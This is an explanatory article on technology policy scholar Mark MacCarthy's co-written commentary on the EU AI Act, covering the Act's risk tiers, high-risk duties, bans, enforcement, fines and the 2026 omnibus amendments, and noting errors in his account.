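# Mark MacCarthy on the EU AI Act

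## The AI Act and MacCarthy's writing on it

Mark MacCarthy is a technology policy scholar who has commented since 2020 on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. According to his Brookings profile, *Mark MacCarthy*, he holds a doctorate in philosophy from Indiana University. He worked as an economist at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, and then on the staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, where he handled telecommunications and broadcasting. He later held senior policy posts at the card network Visa and at the Software & Information Industry Association, a software trade body. He is now a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and teaches at Georgetown University, where his courses cover AI ethics and the governance of new technologies.

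### The Act in outline

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amend and adopt them. The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst (2026) trace its core structure to Europe's product safety regime. The Act applies to software the same method that regime uses for products such as toys and machinery. The maker must establish that a product meets legal requirements before selling it, and public authorities then monitor the market for products that don't.

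For most AI systems, the Act's duties depend on how the system is used. The same text-analysis technique can separate spam from other mail or weak job applicants from strong ones. The Act places almost no duties on the spam filter, but it subjects the recruitment tool to the heaviest duties that apply to any system allowed on the market.

The Act bans some uses outright. Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a law firm's summary, gives the example of social scoring, in which governments grade citizens by their conduct. The Act permits high-risk uses, which can harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, but according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), such systems must meet a set of requirements to enter the EU market. A system counts as high-risk if it is part of a product that safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or if its purpose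 is on a list in the Act, which includes hiring, education and credit scoring.

Chatbots and deepfakes (artificial images, video or sound that pass for real) are ordinarily subject only to transparency duties. People must be told that they are talking to a machine or that the content is synthetic. Everything else is more or less free of new obligations, and Freshfields puts spam filters and AI in video games in this class. The classes can overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants is a high-risk system, and the applicants must also be told that they are talking to a machine.

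The Act does not cover pre-market testing or systems built solely for scientific research, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *What to take away from the European law on artificial intelligence*. An American company that places an AI system on the EU market has the same duties as a German one, and the Act can also apply to a company that stays out of the EU market if people in the EU use its system's output.

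### Who has to do what

If a software company in Ohio writes a program that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and a Belgian supermarket chain licenses it to hire cashiers, the Ohio company is the provider because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The chain is the deployer because it uses the system in its work. If the chain's own programmers had written the software, the chain would be both. The applicants are neither, although the program affects them most. Pillsbury's *EU AI Act*, another law firm's guide, adds that importers and distributors also have duties, so a Dutch company that resold the program to the chain would have some too.

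Before the program goes on sale in the EU, the Ohio company has to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the program meets the requirements for high-risk systems. The company looks at the quality of its training data, its technical documentation and the information it gives the supermarket. It also checks that a human can overrule the rankings, and that the program is accurate and secure enough for the job.

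The company runs this check on hiring software itself. MacCarthy wrote most of his work about the Act with Kenneth Propp, who teaches European Union law at Georgetown. When the Commission first proposed the procedure, MacCarthy and Propp (2021) wrote in *Machines Learn That Brussels Writes the Rules* that outside assessors would check facial identification systems and consumer products that already needed a third-party safety check. Once the check is complete, the provider draws up a declaration of conformity and puts a mark on the system. The provider must then monitor how the system performs in use. If the supermarket chain substantially reworks the program, the chain must assess it again.

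The terms changed between drafts, which can confuse readers of MacCarthy's older articles. The Commission's first policy paper, in 2020, used "developers" and "deployers". The 2021 proposal used "providers" and "users", where "user" meant the supermarket chain, not a member of the public typing into a chatbot. The final Act kept "provider" and went back to "deployer".

### The chapter on general-purpose models

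The CV program is easy to classify because it has one purpose. A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is harder to classify because it can draft a letter, write computer code or rank CVs, and its developer may not know which of these a customer intends. The Commission's 2021 text gave little help with such models. Marcus (2023), in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to Deal with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, observed that the draft might have suited the technology of its day but did not anticipate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

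Even an up-to-date list of uses would have left a gap, because a law that attaches duties to specific uses leaves a loophole for the most powerful models. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies this problem as the reason lawmakers added new provisions to the draft. They wrote a separate chapter that places duties on the provider of a model, whatever customers later do with it. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, and one trigger is the amount of computation used in training. If the Ohio company builds its CV program on a model from OpenAI, OpenAI has duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, and the Ohio company still has its own as the provider of a high-risk system.

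This chapter nearly stopped the law from passing. In November 2023, with Parliament and Council in the final negotiations, France and Germany asked for the planned rules on foundation models, as large general-purpose models were then called, to be withdrawn. They argued that the rules would hurt European companies such as the French start-up Mistral. Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended a meeting early in response. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that when he left the room, he would have put the chances of passage between zero and 10% (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*). The Act passed with the chapter included.

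### Dates

The law took more than four years to get from a policy paper to the statute book, and its duties take effect in stages.

- **19 February 2020:** the Commission published a White Paper on artificial intelligence, a document that floats a policy before any legal text exists, and invited comments until 19 May.
- **21 April 2021:** the Commission proposed the regulation.
- **June 2024:** EU lawmakers signed the Act. The European Commission's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* dates adoption to 2023, the year in which the negotiators struck their political deal, but the formal steps came in 2024.
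- **1 August 2024:** the Act entered into force, which started the clock for its various duties.
- **2 February 2025:** the bans began to apply, as the European Parliament's *EU AI Act* records. The rules on general-purpose models followed in August 2025.
- **19 November 2025:** the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws at once. One of its two parts concerned the AI Act and would delay the high-risk rules, the first of which were due in August 2026.
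- **27 July 2026:** the amending law entered into force, three days after its publication, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list and in August 2028 for those inside regulated products.

In December 2026, the Ohio company does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements for its CV program, but OpenAI has had duties under the Act for its models for more than a year.

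### MacCarthy's texts on the Act

Most of what MacCarthy has published about the law is in four articles, all co-written. *The EU's White Paper on AI* (MacCarthy and Propp, 2020) examined the Commission's opening plan. It appeared in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, on 5 March 2020, about two weeks after the plan's release. Their article on the proposed regulation, *Machines Learn That Brussels Writes the Rules*, first appeared in Lawfare in April 2021, and the website AI-Regulation.com reprinted it eight days after the proposal. *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation* (MacCarthy and Propp, 2025), published in Lawfare on 15 December 2025, analysed the omnibus proposal and the Commission's plans for data protection law.

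Brookings published the latest of the four, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026), on 29 July 2026. MacCarthy wrote it with a different co-author, David Beier, a managing director at the investment firm Bay City Capital, and for a different audience, American lawmakers. It mentions the EU law in a single sentence, about thresholds based on computing power.

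Because all four have two authors, readers cannot safely attribute any opinion in them to MacCarthy alone. Propp was legal counsellor at the US Mission to the EU in Brussels from 2011 to 2015, and he also advises companies on transatlantic digital policy, according to his biography under the 2025 article. Google, which provides general-purpose models, is a Brookings donor. Brookings discloses this under the 2026 article and states that no donation influenced the findings.

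The dates of these articles affect how far one can rely on them. MacCarthy and Propp read the rules most closely in April 2021, when they were still a draft. Parliament and Council then spent three years changing that draft, so the final text may include some of what MacCarthy and Propp found missing. In December 2025 they wrote about the adopted law, but mainly about proposed changes to it, and they summarised the Act itself in a few lines. One of those lines is imprecise because it seems to group general-purpose systems such as chatbots with the high-risk uses that face the strictest requirements. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter and ordinarily requires only transparency from a chatbot.

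The known record contains no article by MacCarthy devoted to the Act between those of 2021 and 2025, and nothing on the subject from 2022 or 2024. He also writes for Tech Policy Press, Project Syndicate, the Washington Post and other outlets, so the record may be incomplete. In *Around the halls*, a 2023 set of short comments on generative AI by Nicol Turner Lee, MacCarthy and other Brookings fellows, he suggested that Congress consider requirements for identification, transparency, risk assessment and copyright protection "along the lines of" the proposed AI Act. This was his third recommendation. His first was money for the agencies that enforce existing law, and he also opposed spending public funds on the prospect of AI systems gaining consciousness and independent agency over humans, which he called "science fiction fantasies". MacCarthy is the sole author of this short comment and of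 a longer commentary of 19 October, Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI law* (2023), which mentions the Act in passing. There he observed that the latest draft seemed to require each member country to set up a single agency for all AI questions. He granted that one agency might treat the technology's risks more uniformly, but asked how it could oversee companies in so many different lines of business.

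MacCarthy also discussed the Franco-German revolt over foundation models that November, as a guest on Lawfare's *The Cyberlaw Podcast*. The only account of what he said is in the host's notes on the episode, which show no more than that he explained how the French and German demands led to the walkout. The host clearly thought the Act premature and blamed its troubles on hostility to American companies, but those remarks are not evidence of MacCarthy's opinion.

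He was on the programme partly to talk about his book, *Regulating Digital Industries*, which had come out on 7 November. In it, MacCarthy (2023) argues for a single US agency to oversee competition, privacy and free speech in the digital industries. According to the publisher's description, the book covers social media, search engines, online retail and mobile apps, and surveys regulatory reform in the United States and abroad. The description does not mention the AI Act.

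## Risk tiers, high-risk rules and the gaps he found

The White Paper of February 2020 divided AI systems into high-risk systems, which would have to pass a check before release, and all others, which would face no new requirements. MacCarthy and Propp called the plan "sensible and thoughtful", and they explained the demand for early checks by listing systems whose faults were found only after they were in use. A Dutch court ruled that a welfare fraud detection program already in use violated human rights. An investigative journalist found bias in the scores that American authorities use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. An independent researcher found racial bias in a health care algorithm that had been running for years.

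They also thought Americans would misread the plan as another example of the EU regulating first. In their view, it was more selective than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, because it targeted particular sectors and uses.

### Which systems count

The White Paper proposed classifying an AI system as high-risk if it operated in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as health care, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and its particular use was also risky. A few uses, including recruitment and facial recognition, would count as high-risk in any sector.

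Banking was not among the sectors the Commission named, so a bank's model for scoring personal loan applicants would have been high-risk only through a vague exception for "specific applications affecting consumer rights".

MacCarthy and Propp's main correction was that the rules should cover every high-risk automated decision system, whatever its technique. The White Paper's definition of AI seemed broad enough to include ordinary statistics, but the Commission wrote mostly about machine learning. A law confined to machine learning would miss existing recidivism scores, which come from regression analysis, an old method that fits a formula to past cases. Those scores create a substantial risk of discrimination against African Americans. For workable definitions, MacCarthy and Propp pointed to a Canadian government directive and a 2019 US bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Their argument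 applies equally to the bank, since lenders have long built credit scores with the same kind of statistics.

The 2021 draft covered these traditional techniques. The adopted definition names no techniques and describes an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, according to *Article 27* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the law. A regression fitted to past loans seems to meet that definition, though a bank with a very simple scorecard might be able to argue that its system does not. The adopted list of high-risk uses, reproduced in *Annex III* on the same website, includes scores for the risk of reoffending when law enforcement authorities use them.

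Critics of the two-way split wanted opposite things. MacCarthy and Propp cited William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, who objected that the requirements would apply either in full or not at all. They found his suggestion of modest duties for moderate-risk systems helpful. They also cited Germany's Data Commission, which had proposed a scale from licensing through closer oversight to partial or complete bans.

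The day after the White Paper appeared, Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, said the Commission "clumsily attempts to bucket" technologies as high-risk or not, according to Nextgov's *White House Tech Chief Calls Europe's AI Principles Clumsy*. He called for a spectrum instead. Crumpler made a similar point, but he wanted to add rules in the middle, while Kratsios wanted many systems to face few rules or none. Kratsios also recommended regulation by sector and use, which is roughly how the White Paper proposed to identify high-risk systems. His complaint is stronger against the next step, where very different systems would face much the same requirements. Aaron Cooper of BSA, a software trade group, told Nextgov that the two classes "aren't unusual buckets", since American regulators also have special procedures for software in medical devices.

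The Commission moved away from the split in 2021. Its draft put bans above the high-risk class and light transparency duties below it, and it replaced the sector test with a list of uses that included credit scoring. The draft also let the Commission update the list without new legislation. The final Act added an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, confirms that a provider who relies on the exemption must document that judgement and register the system.

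The Commission's guidelines classify a system that evaluates creditworthiness as high-risk whatever else it does, according to the Irish law firm William Fry. The bank therefore can't avoid the high-risk class by building its credit score into a larger program. A tool it uses only to detect financial fraud is exempt.

### The bans

In their 2021 article, MacCarthy and Propp warned that there "may be less here than meets the eye" in the draft's prohibitions. One ban covered systems that cause physical or psychological harm through subliminal techniques or by exploiting people's age or disability. They connected this ban with "dark patterns", designs that trick people into acting against their own interests, for example by giving a website more personal data than it needs. The draft left an agency to decide which designs were manipulative, so the ban's effect depended on later enforcement.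 They regarded the ban on social scoring by public authorities as largely "a matter of optics", a way to reject systems reportedly under development in China.

The draft also barred police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing children, prevent a specific terrorist threat or pursue suspects in serious crimes. French police could still scan a railway station for suspects after a bomb threat. The ban did not appear to cover searches of recorded footage, so European police might still run them, as the FBI did after the Capitol riot of January 2021.

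Lawmakers later regulated searches of recorded footage without banning them. Under Article 26, in the European Commission's edition of the law, police who search for a particular suspect must request authorisation within 48 hours, unless they are identifying a suspect for the first time based on objective facts about the offence. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, or take an adverse decision based only on a match. A Capitol-style search would therefore probably remain legal.

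The Act may not cover the railway station case, because it does not apply when agencies invoke national security. *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CFG, reports that France led the effort to widen this exemption, with support from Italy and Sweden.

Two further bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, cover AI systems that produce realistic sexual images or recordings of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. An agency has little to interpret when a system is intended to produce such material. But when such output is only a foreseeable result of the design, the agency must still judge whether the provider's safeguards were "reasonable and adequate", so the difficulty MacCarthy and Propp described in 2021 remains.

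### What the bank has to do

Because the bank built its model for its own use, it is both provider and deployer. Under the 2021 draft, it would have needed training data that were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No lender has such data, because a bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to and knows much less about the applicants it turned away. The adopted wording is more realistic. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's edition, requires data that are "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

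The bank would also have to write technical documentation describing the model, the data used to validate and test it, and its accuracy. Loan officers would need enough information about its logic, training data and known risks to understand and control its output. The design would have to help them resist "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. It would also have to let them overrule a score or stop the system. The model would have to be accurate enough for its purpose, remain so in use, and withstand errors and deliberate attacks.

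After launch, the bank would have to correct any problems its monitoring revealed. If the model kept learning from new loans and changed substantially, the bank would have to repeat the conformity assessment.

MacCarthy and Propp compared the high-risk rules with the governance programmes that US financial regulators already expect banks to have for their models, citing a 2017 letter from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. They agreed with the Commission that many diligent companies already worked this way. The comparison makes the rules look much more familiar to American readers, at least for banks, but a small software company that sells hiring tools has no such tradition. The final Act relies on a similar overlap in Europe by treating a bank that follows EU financial rules on internal governance as meeting its duty as a deployer to monitor the AI system.

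### Testing for discrimination

MacCarthy and Propp approved of this structure but found gaps in it, and they wrote the most about bias. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's binding articles, repeatedly raised concerns about bias, but the articles did little to address it. MacCarthy and Propp wanted providers to assess disparate impact and publish the results. A lending model has a disparate impact if it refuses, say, women much more often than men, even if nobody programmed it to consider sex. To find out, the bank has to compare outcomes for the two groups.

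No article in the draft clearly required a comparison between protected groups, though several provisions came close. The draft allowed providers to use data on race and gender to detect bias, required some systems to guard against "possibly biased outputs", and required technical documentation to include metrics on potentially discriminatory impacts. Only regulators could see that documentation, and they had to request it. The draft did plainly require providers to measure accuracy and disclose it to users, but an overall accuracy figure is a poor substitute for a comparison between groups because it does not show which applicants the errors affect.

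MacCarthy and Propp left one relevant provision off their list. The draft's article on data already required providers to examine their data sets for possible biases, although it didn't specify which ones. *Preparing for the EU AI Act*, an article by the law firm Baker Botts, gives a much fuller version that incorporates Parliament's June 2023 amendments. That version covers biases that could harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and it requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The final Article 10 has nearly the same wording.

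This meets part of the criticism, because the bank now has to look for bias in its data and act on what it finds. A bank can hardly test for ethnic bias without data on ethnicity, which privacy law ordinarily restricts. The Act lets providers process such data when strictly necessary for this purpose, and they must delete it afterwards. The 2026 amendments extended the permission to deployers and to lower-risk systems. But Article 10 covers data sets and does not expressly require the bank to compare refusal rates between groups. It also does not require the bank to publish anything.

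*Article 27*, in the European Commission's edition, also requires lenders, unlike most private deployers, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a credit-scoring system. The bank must describe how and how often it will use the model, which groups the model is likely to affect, what specific harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the bank will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It must send the results to the supervising authority, but the article doesn't require it to show them to applicants. Rejected applicants therefore still could not check the bank's lending for disparate impact, but a national equality body could, because it can obtain documentation through the authority if it needs it for its work.

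### Telling people that a system is scoring them

The 2021 draft required disclosure for chatbots, deepfakes, and systems that recognised people's emotions or sorted them by sex or ethnicity. MacCarthy and Propp pointed out that this left out the decisions that matter most to people. Under the draft, a bank could refuse an applicant a loan without telling her that an algorithm had scored her.

In 2021, the GDPR already gave the loan applicant some rights over decisions made solely by a machine, but those rights might not apply if a loan officer used the score to make the decision. The draft AI Act gave her no general right to know that an AI system had scored her.

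Lawmakers closed this gap with Article 26, which requires deployers of systems on the high-risk list to tell people when a system makes or helps make a decision about them. The bank must therefore tell the applicant about the model even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

Beyond notice, *Article 86* of the Act gives a person the right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused loan could qualify. The right applies only where other EU law gives no equivalent, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that it matters only when the GDPR offers no explanation.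 In practice, the right should mainly help applicants whose files were reviewed by a human.

She still has to wait for most of this. The duty to inform her starts on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The right to an explanation starts on 2 August 2026, according to the same website's *Article 86*, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those do not apply until December 2027. It is doubtful that anyone can use the right before then. If the bank starts using its model before that date and never significantly changes the design, the high-risk duties may not apply to the model at all.

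### Checks that the provider runs itself

MacCarthy and Propp had described checks before sale as the proposal's major innovation, so they were disappointed that most providers would do the checks themselves. They wrote that a conformity assessment is "a procedure, not a document". No audit report would exist for a regulator or the public to read, and a provider such as a bank could withhold even its declaration of conformity from the public.

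They overstated the problem. Although a regulator would have no audit report to read, their own article explains that national authorities would have access to all the documentation and data they needed, and to source code if necessary.

The draft also required providers of listed systems to register them in a public EU database and supply a copy of the declaration of conformity, along with instructions for use in most cases. MacCarthy and Propp did not mention the database, and it substantially weakens their claim that the declaration could stay hidden. An applicant could have found the bank's statement that its model complied with the law, though they were right that she could not have found the evidence behind it.

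The adopted Act largely keeps the arrangement. *Article 43*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, requires an internal control procedure for every listed use except biometrics, with no notified body (an outside assessor that a government has approved). *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, also in the firm's copy, has the bank check its own quality management system and examine its own technical documentation against the requirements.

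The Act also kept the public database, in *Article 71* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). According to a recital on the same site, public bodies should register the high-risk systems they use, while other deployers may choose whether to do so. If the bank had bought its model from a software company, the company would have to register it, but the bank could keep its own name out of the database.

An outside audit might have helped the applicant less than one would hope. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", hard law around a softer interior of technical standards, and object that it treats AI systems as products when they are closer to bureaucratic processes. If they are right, an auditor could certify that the bank's model met every standard and still miss an unfair lending policy, because the unfairness could come from where the bank set the cut-off or how its staff treated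 borderline scores.

### The platforms' algorithms

MacCarthy and Propp wrote that "Big Tech emerges virtually unscathed" from the 2021 draft. The high-risk list omitted the algorithms behind social media, search, online shopping, app stores and mobile operating systems, although Big Tech companies did much of the most advanced AI research and public concern about their algorithms was growing. For example, a bank would have had to document every feature of its loan model under the high-risk rules, but those rules did not cover the ranking algorithm of a platform where it advertised the loans. Some recommendation or ad-tracking systems might have fallen under the ban on manipulation, but only if a regulator decided so case by case.

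They suggested that the AI proposal may have been "focused elsewhere" because the Commission had recently proposed two other laws aimed at the American tech giants. The Digital Services Act dealt with how platforms handle content and the risks they create, and the Digital Markets Act dealt with their market power.

In June 2023 Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, the algorithms that choose which posts a user sees, to the high-risk list. The change was dropped during negotiations with the Council and does not appear in the adopted Annex III. A few entries could still affect platforms, including those covering systems that place targeted job advertisements and systems intended to influence how people vote. A news feed that affects an election as a side effect of maximising attention would not clearly fall under the voting entry, because that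 entry depends on the system's purpose.

The 2026 amendments did not add recommender systems to the high-risk list, but this omission is less serious than it looked in April 2021. The Digital Services Act, which became law in 2022, requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks of their services, reduce them and undergo audits. The 2026 amendments put AI systems built into those services under the AI Office and made the Digital Services Act's assessments the starting point for examining them.

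## Enforcement, delay and the 2025 amendments

The 2021 draft left most enforcement to the member states, under a scheme that MacCarthy and Propp called "particularly baroque". If the Belgian authority found that the Ohio company's CV program discriminated against women, it could order the company to fix the program or take it off the market. Another member state, or the Commission, could object to the order and trigger an EU-wide consultation that might reverse it. Governments did not have to create a new AI regulator, so the company might face a labour inspectorate in one country and a privacy regulator in the next.

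The draft also created a European Artificial Intelligence Board to issue guidance and help develop technical standards. Each national authority would have a seat, but the Commission would chair it. National regulators run the equivalent board for data protection, so MacCarthy and Propp expected the Commission to have a leading role in AI that it lacks in privacy.

The Commission instead got that role through its AI Office, which did not exist in the 2021 draft. The Office alone supervises general-purpose models, and the 2026 amendments put many AI systems under it too. The Commission does not chair the board. Ireland, which held the Council's rotating presidency, chaired the board's meeting of 18 November 2026, and an elected chair will take over from the next one, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

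The official text of those amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes the Office responsible for supervising any system whose developer, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool that ran on its own model, the Office would supervise OpenAI, while the Belgian authority would supervise the supermarket chain that used the tool. National authorities still supervise the Ohio company's program because it runs on someone else's model. They also supervise some systems that would otherwise fall to the Office, including those for critical infrastructure, the courts and regulated products. A national authority that suspects OpenAI of a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

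For the systems it supervises, the Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its files and seal its offices during an inspection. If the company refuses to cooperate, the Office can charge a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. This scheme is more centralised than the one in the draft, but hardly any simpler.

### The fines

MacCarthy and Propp wrote of the "eye-catching severity" of the proposed penalties. A company that sold a system for a banned purpose, or broke the rules on training data, could be fined up to 30 million euros or 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. Other breaches carried smaller fines.

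*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the adopted Act raised the maximum fine for banned practices to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover. For most other breaches, now including bad training data, the limit is 15 million euros or 3%. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum fine for a banned practice therefore rose from 600 million euros under the draft to 700 million, while the maximum for bad training data fell from 600 million to 300 million.

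The "whichever is higher" rule is hard on mid-sized companies. One with 600 employees and a turnover of 100 million euros could have been fined up to 15 million euros, which is 15% of its turnover, for an ordinary breach. The 2026 amendments limit such fines to the lower of the two figures for companies of about this size, so the most this company could now be fined is 3 million euros.

### What the omnibus changed

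In their December 2025 article, MacCarthy and Propp reviewed the Commission's proposed amendments, the most important of which would postpone the high-risk duties. The Commission wanted more time to prepare the technical standards and guidelines that companies would need in order to comply. MacCarthy and Propp thought lawmakers would probably act during 2026, and lawmakers did, though it was close.

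Negotiators for the European Parliament and Council had expected a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed over the Act's list of product safety laws. On 7 May they reached a provisional agreement that, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, kept the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

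| Subject | Proposal, as MacCarthy and Propp described it | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems on the Act's own list | Duties start on 2 December 2027, or six months after standards are available if that is earlier | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties start on 2 August 2028, or 12 months after standards are available if that is earlier | 2 August 2028 |
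| Listed systems whose provider claims an exemption | Provider documents its reasoning but no longer registers the system | Provider does both, with a shorter registration form |
| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Allowed for all AI systems where "necessary" | Allowed for all AI systems and models, but only where "strictly necessary" |
| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Duty passes from companies to the Commission and member states | Companies must support staff learning but need not guarantee any level of it |
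| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Later deadline of 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| Plans for monitoring systems after sale | Commission guidance replaces a compulsory template | Same, with guidance due by 2 September 2027 |

Parliament and Council accepted the delay but restored much of what the Commission had wanted to remove, including the public registration of exempted systems.

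MacCarthy and Propp judged the proposals "minor modifications" that left the Act able to work as a comprehensive framework. They noted that national authorities could still act against a system that complied with the Act but posed a significant risk. Their judgment fits the final law even better, since it was milder than the proposal on several points. Raposo (2026) takes the opposing view that the Act overregulates, but reaches much the same conclusion in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complaining that the changes are "more cosmetic than real".

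However, the 16-month delay exempts another 16 months' worth of products from the high-risk requirements, some of them permanently. MacCarthy and Propp wrote that the delay leaves the substantive requirements unchanged, which is true of the text. But the Act generally exempts systems that reach the market before the requirements apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Union's amending law makes clear that the exemption covers every later copy of the same type and model. If the Ohio company launches its CV program in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to new customers for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

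Lawmakers also moved machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk requirements, a structural change that the article does not mention. They told the Commission to write equivalent rules into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. Whether this weakens protection depends on what the Commission writes. For other products, the Commission can lift particular duties under the Act where existing safety law protects people equally well.

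The other half of the package, which the July 2026 law does not include, would amend the GDPR. It would let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without documenting each person's consent, and would narrow the definition of personal data. MacCarthy and Propp thought the narrower definition was "hardly groundbreaking", since it followed a recent ruling of the EU's top court, but they considered the AI training change more significant. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems called the proposals the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years.

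### Three errors in their account

MacCarthy and Propp gave the length of the delay as 16 or 24 months. Sixteen is right for systems on the Act's own list, such as the CV program. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the delay is 12 months, not 24, because Article 113 of the original Act had already set a later date, 2 August 2027. MacCarthy and Propp seem to have counted both delays from August 2026.

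MacCarthy and Propp also wrote that providers of high-risk systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights. But Article 27 of the Act, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places this duty on certain deployers, namely public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and a few others such as lenders. The Ohio company therefore has no such duty for its CV program, though a public hospital that used the program to hire nurses would. They were right that the assessment survived the amendments. The Commission has drafted a template for it and is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

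The third error is that they appear to group chatbots with high-risk uses, which could lead a company to think the omnibus had postponed the rules for chatbots too. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that banks that welcomed the delay for high-risk systems still had to start telling customers about their chatbots in August 2026.

None of these errors undermines their general verdict, but a company should not plan its compliance from the article.

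### European worries or American pressure

MacCarthy and Propp argued that the Commission was responding more to fears at home that its rules were holding back European companies than to the Trump administration. They traced the change of course to a report that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the EU. The report found that Europe had failed to build an innovative technology economy.

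Their main evidence was that the Commission's package did not touch the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act, the two laws they thought Washington was most likely to attack. In the same week, the Commission began investigating whether to bring the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft under the stricter duties of the Digital Markets Act. In early December it opened competition investigations into Meta and Google, and fined X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act.

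The delay may still have been a response to American pressure. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he said discriminated against American companies. On 24 November, five days after the Commission published the omnibus, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. The Commission could have held firm on the platform laws and still offered a concession on the AI Act, where a delay would also help American providers. The fines and investigations show that the Commission did not give in everywhere, but they don't rule out such a concession.

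Other evidence supports MacCarthy and Propp better than the examples they chose. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act, and in September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The European standards bodies had also missed two deadlines for the technical standards by the time the Commission proposed the delay, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). That would have made the August 2026 start date hard to meet even without concerns about competitiveness or pressure from Washington. American pressure may have made the decision easier, but the Commission had enough reasons of its own to propose a delay.

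### Whether deregulation is the right lever

MacCarthy and Propp's more ambitious claim in the 2025 article is that the Commission "might well be choosing the wrong policy lever". They doubted that lighter rules would bring many European companies into the AI market. American companies complain constantly about the cost of EU regulation, but MacCarthy and Propp asked whether that cost stops European companies from entering a market or expanding in it.

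They drew on Anu Bradford, a Columbia law professor known for her work on the EU's influence over other countries' rules. She blames obstacles that relaxing the AI Act would not remove. A start-up that expands from France to Poland still meets different national rules, despite the single market. It has trouble raising large sums because Europe's capital markets are underdeveloped. If it fails, harsh bankruptcy laws can punish its founders for years, which discourages people from taking the risk.

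MacCarthy and Propp added that Europe was copying the wrong part of American policy. They thought the effective part was industrial policy: subsidies and tax credits for chip makers and AI developers, faster permits, and priority access to energy for data centres. They suggested that Europe consider similar measures and expand the proposed Industrial Accelerator Act, which would require up to 70% of the content of critical products to be made in Europe. They also mentioned government purchasing, since EU states were debating whether to favour European suppliers over large American companies.

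Critics such as Raposo think the Act's demands on high-risk systems are themselves excessive. Mills reports that the Commission expects compliance to cost an extra 23,850 to 40,400 euros for certain high-risk systems. This is trivial for a bank, but it could be a serious expense for a start-up with five employees and several hiring or medical products that has yet to make its first sale. Late standards and unprepared authorities also made the burden heavier than expected, according to the amending law.

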